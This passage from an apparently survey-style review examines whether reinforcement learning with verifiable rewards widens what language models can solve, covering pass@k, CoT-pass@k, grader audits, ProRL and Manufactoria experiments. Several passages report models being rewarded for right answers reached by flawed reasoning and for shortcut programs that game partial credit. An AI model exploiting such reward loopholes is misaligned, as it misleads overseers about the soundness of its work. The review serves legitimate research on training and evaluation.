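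### How the curves cross

On Minerva, the trained 32-billion-parameter model led at small k, but its starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, reinforcement learning gave an initial lead of nearly 30 points, but the starting model still overtook the trained one as k grew. The curves for programming and visual reasoning had much the same shape. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, a separate study from May 2025, repeated the comparison on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and also found that RLVR raised accuracy but not pass@k at large k.

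A hypothetical example with two problems shows how pass@k curves can cross. Suppose the starting model solves each problem in 5% of its samples, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of its samples and never solves the second. The trained model's pass@1 is 45%, against 5% for the starting model. At k = 128, the trained model's pass@k is close to 50%, while the starting model's is 99.9%.

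Something similar happened on Minerva. After training, there were more problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time, more that it never solved, and fewer that it solved in 10% or 20% of samples. So training concentrated probability on some solutions at the expense of others.

A pass@k curve shows only the net change, so a model that gained five problems and lost ten would look the same as one that only lost five. To distinguish such cases, Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its SimpleRLZoo version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the programming model lost four and gained one.

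*Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?*, a blog summary of the paper's revised version, gives the same breakdown for MATH500. With 128 samples each, the starting model alone solved 3.6% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 1.0% (five problems). With 1,024 samples, the starting model solved those five as well.

The AIME24 result is limited evidence because the trained model could show something new on only seven problems, the ones the starting model had not solved. It solved none of them. If the problems are treated as independent trials, the same calculation that bounds a success probability after repeated failures gives an upper bound of about 35% on the trained model's true success rate.

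Another comparison shows how easily a small number of samples can suggest a new ability. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their model, trained by reinforcement learning, solved four AIME24 problems with 64 samples that its starting model could not. Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model more heavily, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. The starting model could already produce all four solutions, though a user who drew only 64 samples would probably not have seen the last one.

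### Checking for lucky answers

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model's guesses are not uniform, but a high pass@k on this contest could still be partly due to luck.

To check whether the models were reaching right answers by luck, Yue and colleagues took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples and read every response with the right answer. On GSM8K, at least one of these responses contained correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems with the starting model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. On the visual questions, the figure was seven of eight for each model.

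For AIME24, the researchers first removed problems whose answers the model could occasionally guess without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the starting model had solved seven. Five of the seven had at least one sound solution, one had none, and one was too ambiguous to classify. The trained model had solved six, four of them with at least one sound solution. The starting model's lead after this check was five to four, which is too small to be strong evidence. The programming results are stronger evidence because a program has to pass every unit test and is very unlikely to do so by chance.

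One of the two responses that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard such checks are. The task is to find how many people in a town of 900 own all four of certain things, given how many own each. The starting model makes a mistake, gets an impossible negative number of people, and tries again. Its last attempt uses a valid formula but gives the sum of the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right.

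A reader could reasonably accept this solution for its method or reject it for its arithmetic. Wen and colleagues objected to the whole study because pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The distinction would matter for a critic, because a judge who checked the arithmetic would find both errors.

### How predictable the trained model's responses were

If a trained model had learned a new way of reasoning, its starting model should find the resulting text surprising. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is

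exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the starting model would have predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, each token was about as uncertain as a coin toss.

*Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?* reports a test on two randomly chosen AIME24 problems. The 7-billion-parameter starting model and its trained version each wrote 16 responses per problem, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote eight. The researchers then computed how predictable each response was to the starting model. The trained model's responses were about as predictable as the more predictable of the starting model's own, so they resembled what the starting model already tended to write. The o1 responses were clearly less predictable.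 The trained model's responses also became steadily more predictable as training went on.

This is evidence that training did not give the model an unfamiliar style of reasoning, at least on these problems. But two problems are very weak evidence for a general claim, and perplexity is poorly suited to detecting a single new idea. Suppose a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20 under the starting model, which means the text is fairly predictable. If one token is changed to a crucial step to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.22, although the model is now far less likely to sample the response.

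A refutation can have low perplexity even if the starting model almost never finds it. For example, a critique of the primes argument might be entirely ordinary apart from the numbers 59 and 509, but the model might almost never find that factorization.

### Six algorithms and a longer run

The models in the main comparison came from different projects with different training recipes. To rule out one poor algorithm as the explanation for the result, Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They started from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, keeping another 821 for testing. They tried PPO, GRPO, DAPO, Reinforce++, RLOO and ReMax. Each step used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, the same batch as in the invented run above, and they applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

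Yue and colleagues measured each algorithm by its "sampling efficiency gap", the starting model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean the trained model solved as many problems in one attempt as the starting model did in 256. On the 821 held-out problems, the gap exceeded 40 points for every algorithm. The paper's text gives a range of 42.6 to 43.9, while the scores in its appendix imply 41.0 to 45.3. On MATH500, where the starting model already did well with one attempt, the gap was about 21 to 23 points.

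The similar gaps suggest that the choice among these six methods matters little. But all six are policy-gradient methods that learn from the model's own samples and a reward at the end, so the test provides little evidence about methods that explore differently. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, at 31.4%, but its resampling required three to six times as many samples per batch.

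The same experiment gives weaker support to the claim that training shrinks coverage. On the held-out problems, the starting model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the starting model's 96.2%. These differences are only a few problems and could be noise, and the curves may cross at larger k, but the starting model was not ahead on every test at k = 256.

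The loss became clearer when training with GRPO continued.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The best-known figures from this run, the rise in pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% and the fall in pass@256, were measured on the training problems. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same 300 steps, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Most of the later improvement therefore applied only to problems the model had practised, and more training on the same 2,000 problems was a poor way to widen the range it could solve.

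The size of the run also limited what it could find. If training drew its problems evenly, each received about 230 rollouts in 450 steps, slightly fewer than the 256 samples used to measure coverage. A problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts would have had only a 21% chance of producing a success, assuming its success probability stayed the same. The starting model had failed a third of the training problems in all 256 attempts, and for most of these, training probably had no success to reward. New solutions to them would have had to come from training on other problems, which updates the same weights. The fall in pass@256 suggests that any such gains were smaller than the losses.

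Yue and colleagues tested whether changes to the training would preserve more coverage. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but the starting model still overtook the trained one at large k. They lacked the computing power to continue this run past 220 steps, and its pass@1 had not yet levelled off, so it is only a weak test of using more rollouts. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

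The third change was to raise the temperature when sampling from the trained model, with no change to training. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's responses less varied, which limits how much it gains from extra attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the temperature until the trained model's responses were about as varied as the starting model's, which on AMC23 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

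### What distillation added

Distillation had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with the starting model, an instruction-tuned version, and Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model beat the starting model at every k they tested, and the curves showed no sign of crossing.

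This comparison shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the negative result for RLVR more credible. It does not show exactly what the distilled model gained, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain mathematical knowledge, habits of checking and much longer reasoning, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The two kinds of training also used different problems and different amounts of text.

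In debate, distillation can teach a critic a refutation only if another model or a person can already write it. A weaker debater could learn from a stronger one this way, but the strongest model available would have no stronger teacher.

### How far the result reaches

Yue and colleagues write in their abstract that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Their data can't establish that much, because even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.3% per attempt.

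Yue and colleagues state their conclusion more carefully elsewhere. On the project's website, they say they do not claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the starting model. They write that training with millions of samples might find a correct answer that has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of being sampled, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a 1 in 10 billion chance. In their NeurIPS talk, they limited the conclusion to "current RLVR in the open-source community" and said that its gains rarely expand what a model can solve.

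The main experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the evidence from larger models is limited. Yue and colleagues later tested a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, but on only 100 MATH500 problems. They also compared Magistral Medium, a strong reasoning model from Mistral, with its starting model. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved seven or eight more problems on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, but its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. Mistral has not disclosed the model's size, and Yue and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

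The choice of problems also matters. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 96.2% of problems with 256 samples, leaving only 19 for which training could have produced a first correct solution. Results can differ on tasks less familiar to the starting model. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model reached about 10% success after training on mazes where its starting model had failed every time in up to 512 attempts.

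Yue and colleagues explain the limit by comparing language with Go, where reinforcement learning has discovered strategies that surprised human experts. A long response can take vastly more forms than a game of Go, so a language model that started from random behaviour would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible responses likely, but it also keeps the model's samples close to what it learned in pretraining. Samples that stray far from that are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

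The researchers suggest remedies such as exploration that builds on earlier attempts, rewards for intermediate steps, and a wider range of training problems so that a model can learn skills gradually and combine them. They also recommend training over several turns, in which a model acts, receives information from its environment and revises its work. The RLVR models in the study wrote one response and received one reward, whereas a debater can read an opponent's reply before speaking again. That reply might point the debater to a flaw it would not have found alone, but the study provides no evidence on how often this would happen.

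The study also does not settle whether much more training of the ordinary kind would produce new solutions. Yue and colleagues leave this question for future work, and their longest reported run ended after 450 steps.

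## Longer training and stricter measures, from mid-2025

The April 2025 study had two weaknesses: it used pass@k, which gives credit for a right answer however the model reached it, and its longest training run lasted only 450 steps. By the end of June 2025, one group had argued that a stricter measure changes the result, and another that longer training does.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

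Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a measure called CoT-pass@k. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A response counts as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. If D of n responses meet both conditions, the estimate is

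CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − D, k) / C(n, k),

which is the usual pass@k formula with a smaller count of successes. If three of ten responses have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@5 is about 0.92 and CoT-pass@5 is 0.50.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a true base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Because there were far too many responses for people to read, they used a smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to grade the reasoning. They instructed it to look for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, and then to answer yes or no. It graded each response three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

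When they counted only final answers, they saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, and the starting model caught up as k grew. But when they measured CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 contest took place after the starting model's training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain that result. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

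In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues list each AIME problem separately, this time with a larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the grader. The table shows how many of the 30 problems in each contest each model succeeded on at least once in 1,024 samples.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, right answer | 26 | 27 |
| AIME 2024, right answer and approved reasoning | 15 | 23 |
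| AIME 2025, right answer | 23 | 26 |
| AIME 2025, right answer and approved reasoning | 9 | 23 |

By the stricter count, the trained model gained 8 problems on one contest and 14 on the other, and lost none. Pass@k can miss large differences between the models. On one AIME 2025 problem, the starting model gave the right answer 160 times and the trained model 154 times, but the grader approved none of the starting model's solutions and 136 of the trained model's.

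Some of the gains are fragile, however, because a single mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. Seven of the 14 gains on AIME 2025 depend on five or fewer approved responses out of 1,024. For one of these, the trained model gave the right answer 454 times and the grader approved four.

Reinforcement learning had also rewarded a lot of bad reasoning. The starting model never found the right answer to one AIME 2024 problem. The trained model found it 1,010 times, but only 48 of those solutions passed a check of their reasoning.

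The rejected solutions vary in how bad they are. In one, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the starting model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still reached the correct answer, 480. Another problem asked for the largest value of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). The model tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4, and correctly declared this the maximum. The grader rejected the solution because it gave no reason why other values could not do better, which is fair if one wants a proof. In a debate, a counterexample such as 59 × 509 is valid however the critic found it, so part of this objection does not apply to refutations that a judge can check directly.

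### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Training rewarded only the final answer, so it may seem odd that the reasoning improved at all. Wen and colleagues explain this with a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is correct, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning. In a large group of rollouts, the average advantage of a response with correct reasoning approaches

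(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

and that of a response with flawed reasoning approaches −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these averages are about +1.87 and −0.21. As long as α is larger than β, training on answers favours correct reasoning.

The theorem is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, because it assumes a group with both successes and failures and describes how training strengthens correct reasoning that the model already samples. Wen and colleagues add that the theorem guarantees nothing about problems outside the training set. For a critic, α would be the chance of winning with a refutation, and β the chance of winning with a spurious critique. If the judge prefers the spurious critique, the signs reverse and training makes refutations rarer.

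In their own reproduction of the DAPO training, the model answered most of the fully optimised training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps. But for the median question, only about 70% of those correct answers came with correct reasoning. Because these questions produce zero-advantage groups, training can no longer remove the remaining flawed reasoning.

### How reliable the grader is

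The stricter measure is only as reliable as its grader. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three graders, including the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues had used. They took 720 solutions with right answers and used a program to insert errors, so that they knew exactly what was wrong with each version.

That model approved 90% of the untouched solutions and 92% of those with one number changed in the middle of the reasoning. When the edit made only the final answer wrong, the model still approved 71%. The two larger graders also missed the changed number. They usually rejected solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, approving 18% and 34%, but they approved more (25% and 54%) when the same wrong value appeared throughout the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two graders mainly check whether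 the reasoning agrees with the answer.

An approval is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Rejections may be more trustworthy. Wen and colleagues read solutions from problems where the starting model had a few right answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the errors the grader had found. That check supports the starting model's low score more than the trained model's high score. The audit is also limited, because a grader could reasonably take a single altered number in a long solution for a slip, and because it did not test gpt-oss-120b, the grader that produced the counts in the table above. The count of 23 approved problems on each contest is probably too high, but the audit does not justify dismissing the whole gap, since the graders do treat the two models' solutions differently.

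For newer models, CoT-pass@k differs little from pass@k. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@64 exceeded CoT-pass@64 by 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models but by only 4.1 points for their successors.

Other researchers dealt with guessing differently. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (August 2025) reports a manual check of a random sample of outputs, in which valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers, especially at large k. This counts against the idea that luck explains the crossing curves. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of a model's responses are correct. This threshold excludes most lucky guesses, but also most rare, valid solutions. With τ at 5%, a refutation that a critic finds once in a hundred attempts would count as missing, although a training run could easily find and reward it.

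### Programming, where guessing rarely works

Wen and colleagues accept ordinary pass@k as reliable for code, so their objection cannot explain why Yue and colleagues' programming curves crossed as well.

In one comparison, AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench tested, with up to 1,024 samples. Skywork-OR1-7B, which has the same starting model, also stayed ahead of it on version 6, though at large k the two differed only on medium and hard problems. In mathematics, a Skywork model showed no clear advantage at large k, even when measured by CoT-pass@k.

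Wu and colleagues tested the same two pairs with 2,048 samples per problem and found almost no difference. On version 6, the starting model solved 64.1% of the problems, AceReason 63.4% and Skywork 62.6%. On version 5, the figures were 62.8%, 62.5% and 62.2%, in the same order. AceReason solved five version 5 problems that the starting model did not, and missed six that the starting model solved. The advantage in code is therefore not yet settled. The starting model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 samples, or the two groups may have used different settings or selections of problems.

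### The case for prolonged training

Mingjie Liu of NVIDIA and colleagues argued for longer training in May 2025 with a method called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. The group found new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledged some loss of coverage as measured by pass@k. Wu and colleagues describe the group as also claiming that training can add a great deal in subjects where the starting model had little practice.

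ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used a modified GRPO that penalized moving away from a reference model. The researchers periodically reset the reference to a more recent version of the model being trained. In theory, training to the ideal end point multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), or about 148 when β = 0.2, and each reset allows another such increase. A one-in-a-million refutation would reach a probability of 0.015% after one full round of training, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. Without resets, the penalty would hold it at 0.015%. But resets only loosen the penalty, and the critic must still sample the refutation before training can reinforce it.

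### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues, including Liu and three other ProRL authors, retested ProRL. For each question, they recorded whether the starting model and the trained model each had at least one verified success within the same number of samples. A question is preserved if both models succeed, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the starting model does, and unsolved if neither does. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they drew 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in the other subjects. They drew half as many for the 14-billion-parameter models.

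| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 and lost 175, of which 9 and 62 were in mathematics.

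Some of these changes are due to chance. If both models had a success probability of 1 in 2,048 on a question, a test with 2,048 samples would count it as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. Such chance changes produce gains and losses equally often, so they cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses, though a few of the gains may be luck.

Guessing may also explain the losses, since the mathematics benchmarks may check only final answers. A starting model that guessed more widely would then seem to know more. But ProRL-1.5B-v1 also lost 24 problems and gained 11 on LiveCodeBench, where guessing hardly helps. Another 26 of its 163 losses came from SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, so the model may have become worse at recalling facts.

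*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a mechanism for such losses. On some problems, the starting model has a common wrong approach and a rare right one. Training can commit the model to the wrong approach before it samples the right one, which makes later successes even less likely. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems during training and found that some the starting model had failed in 256 samples became solvable, while a larger number became unsolvable.

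Wu and colleagues tracked a run that trained ProRL's starting model with the DAPO algorithm, and more steps did not help. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, it was briefly ahead of the starting model but ended behind. The run did not use ProRL's full recipe, so it does not show that prolonged training with resets has the same effect.

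### Where ProRL solved more

The totals above leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles included in ProRL's training. Wu and colleagues tested 15 of its tasks separately, drawing up to 16,384 samples per question. On nine tasks, both models solved every question given enough samples. On three, ProRL still led at the largest number of samples tested, and on the other three the starting model overtook it. The table shows five of the tasks.

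| Task | Starting model, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Starting model, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| leg_counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. With 20 points, the starting model's coverage rose from 41% at 1,024 samples to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096, where the test stopped. Coverage was still climbing steeply and might well have reached 100% with a few thousand more samples.

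The gain on boxnet, a planning task, is more convincing. ProRL solved 37% with 1,024 samples, while the starting model solved 31% with 4,096 and 35% with 16,384. On arc_1d, where the model has to work out how one row of digits turns into another, ProRL led by 11 points at 2,048 samples.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for these gains. The starting model may have been able to do each part of a task but rarely all of them in one response, as when a critic must both test k = 6 and factor 30,031. Or training may have taught the model to write answers in the form the checking program expects. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the checking program to accept more of the starting model's formats, so formatting is less likely to explain the whole gain.

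The leg_counting task shows the opposite effect, with ProRL solving 30% of the questions whether it had two samples or 1,024. Across five mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's wording had become less predictable from token to token, but its final answers had become less varied. A critic trained this way could phrase the same few objections in many ways without finding a new one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on boxnet in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The model's pass@1 on boxnet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%, while coverage fell on most mathematics tests. Since the model had no practice on boxnet during this training, the improvement must have carried over from mathematics through the shared weights.

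Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 responses from each model per question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, against 3.24 for the starting model, but 12.7% of its responses followed a method absent from the starting model's 16. For one programming problem, all 16 of the starting model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the starting model never uses a method, because a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

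### Supervised fine-tuning from the same start

Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the DeepMath-103K dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning had a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the problems, the starting model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%.

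After fine-tuning, the model solved 49 OlympiadBench questions that the starting model had not, but no longer solved 25 that it had. After reinforcement learning, it gained 25 and lost 61. Fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The starting model could therefore learn to solve more problems. But fine-tuning gave the model more information, because it supplied complete solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model had to find them itself.

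### Disputes about facts and about the word "new"

Several of these disagreements are factual. Researchers could settle the LiveCodeBench dispute by running both models on the same problems with the same settings and more samples. People with enough mathematical training could estimate how often each model reasons correctly by reading a random selection of approved and rejected solutions without knowing which model wrote them. It is also unclear whether long training itself helps, because ProRL also differed from most earlier runs in its range of tasks and its resets. Testing this would require runs that differ only in the number of training steps.

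On the hard graph-colouring task, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, and the starting and trained models both solved every question with 2,048 samples. Wu and colleagues class those questions as preserved, but someone who sees one answer per question could accept the same results and reasonably say that the model had learned to colour graphs. The gains that Wen and colleagues report can also be interpreted in more than one way. On one AIME 2025 problem, the grader approved none of the starting model's 1,024 solutions and 978 of the trained model's. The starting model may have been unable to solve the problem properly, or it may have been able to do so once in 2,000 attempts.

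A rise from 12% to 96% would be valuable for a critic with one speech per turn, but it would not show that training can find a refutation the critic almost never samples, because at 12% successes are common from the start. The 20-vertex task comes closer to that case. The starting model solved only about 2% of questions with eight samples each, so almost every group of eight would have failed at first. ProRL reached 88% with a single sample. Practice on easier graphs, which the starting model could colour 14% of the time, may have supplied the early rewards, but Wu and colleagues did not test this separately.

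## Controlled tests on problems the starting model fails, 2025 to 2026

ProRL trained on too many tasks at once to show where its early rewards on the 20-vertex graphs came from. Several groups have since run experiments that can separate the possible sources of such rewards. Some invented tasks that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Others pretrained small models themselves, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. All of them then chose which problems to use in reinforcement learning, and tested the model on problems it had rarely or never solved before that training.

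### A puzzle language with no successes in 128 attempts

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote a small text language for describing the factories, in which one kind of component reads and removes the colour at the front of the tape and another adds a colour at the end. The language is new, and solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, so a model is very unlikely to have seen such programs.

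In the family of problems called HAS, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject it otherwise. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, made 128 attempts at each HAS problem and solved none. On the 100 test problems, that would be 12,800 failures, which puts its average success probability below about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence. For any single problem, the 128 failures only show that the success probability is below 2.3%, at the same confidence level.

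Training used 742 other HAS problems, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. GRPO stalled when only fully correct programs earned a reward. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a step with no successes did not change the weights. The stalled run therefore amounted to sampling 768 more programs from the starting model at each step, which is stronger evidence than the 128 attempts that solutions were rare.

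Sun, Cao and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program with the share of tests it passed. If four programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests, their normalised advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whereas a pass/fail reward gives all four an advantage of zero. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. One reason may be that partial credit also rewards approaches that don't lead to a full solution. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is right, without reading the tape.

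The model found the solution when it trained first on partial credit and then on the pass/fail reward, but not with partial credit alone. The researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward after about 100 steps. For roughly another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. The success rate then rose quickly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved every test problem. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model went through the same stages on HAS.

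A short warm-up may matter so much because it shortens the wait for a success. If it raised the success probability to just 1 in 10,000, 768 rollouts per step would yield a success about every 13 steps, or roughly 35 during the plateau.

Sun, Cao and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term researchers first used in 2022 for small networks that memorise their training examples and generalise only much later. They interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. That may be right, but the success rate could also jump without a sudden discovery. If every rewarded program multiplies the odds of success by the same small factor, progress speeds up, because rewards come more often as success becomes more likely. Under this simple assumption, climbing from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about as long as climbing from 0.2% to 50%.

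This also makes stopping a run early risky. Someone who had ended the HAS run after 400 steps would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach the task.

### Shortening the plateau

Experience replay was one of two additions that made the jump happen earlier. The researchers stored correct programs and put up to three recent ones into later groups for the same problem. After the jump, however, training converged more slowly than without replay, probably because the stored programs came from an earlier version of the model.

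The other was feedback that showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. This is the closest the experiment came to a debate, where an opponent's reply can point to an error. The feedback made training less stable, and a common failure was keeping the wrong program even after seeing the failed tests.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but the choice of puzzles mattered. The researchers first trained the model on three basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. In REGEX, the program checks whether a tape matches a repeating pattern, for example one or more copies of blue, red, blue followed by any number of red pairs. In COMPR, it treats the colours as binary digits and checks, for example, whether the number is at least 27. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but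 its success rate stayed low after training on COMPR.

Both REGEX and HAS require a program to find patterns in a sequence, while COMPR is about the size of a number. This is direct evidence that practice carries over between tasks through shared weights, and that the effect can be narrow. A trainer cannot predict which of two tasks will help just from knowing that they are about equally hard.

The warm-up was not enough on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program during training.

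### How far the trained skill carried over

The HAS test problems came from the same family as the training problems, so the perfect score shows only that the model could handle new colour sequences. To measure wider transfer, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the same starting model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so it needed no warm-up. Training covered six kinds of basic problem, including ones with rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

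The trained model succeeded 70% to 85% of the time on new basic problems. With faster balls and more complicated shapes, its success rate fell to 50% to 75% on easy variants, 15% to 50% on medium ones, and under 10% on hard ones. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training.

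The last group of tests used starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat, and the model's success rate on these stayed near zero. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but not to problems that Sun, Cao and colleagues designed to need a different approach.

### Training at the edge of competence

Qwen3's exact pretraining data is not public. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems.

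Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. A program turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in schools. Problems with more arithmetic operations are harder, and pretraining covered those with 2 to 10 operations. Since the graph is known, another program can check every step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if all its steps and its final answer matched, which excludes the correct answers reached by luck that complicated the AIME comparisons.

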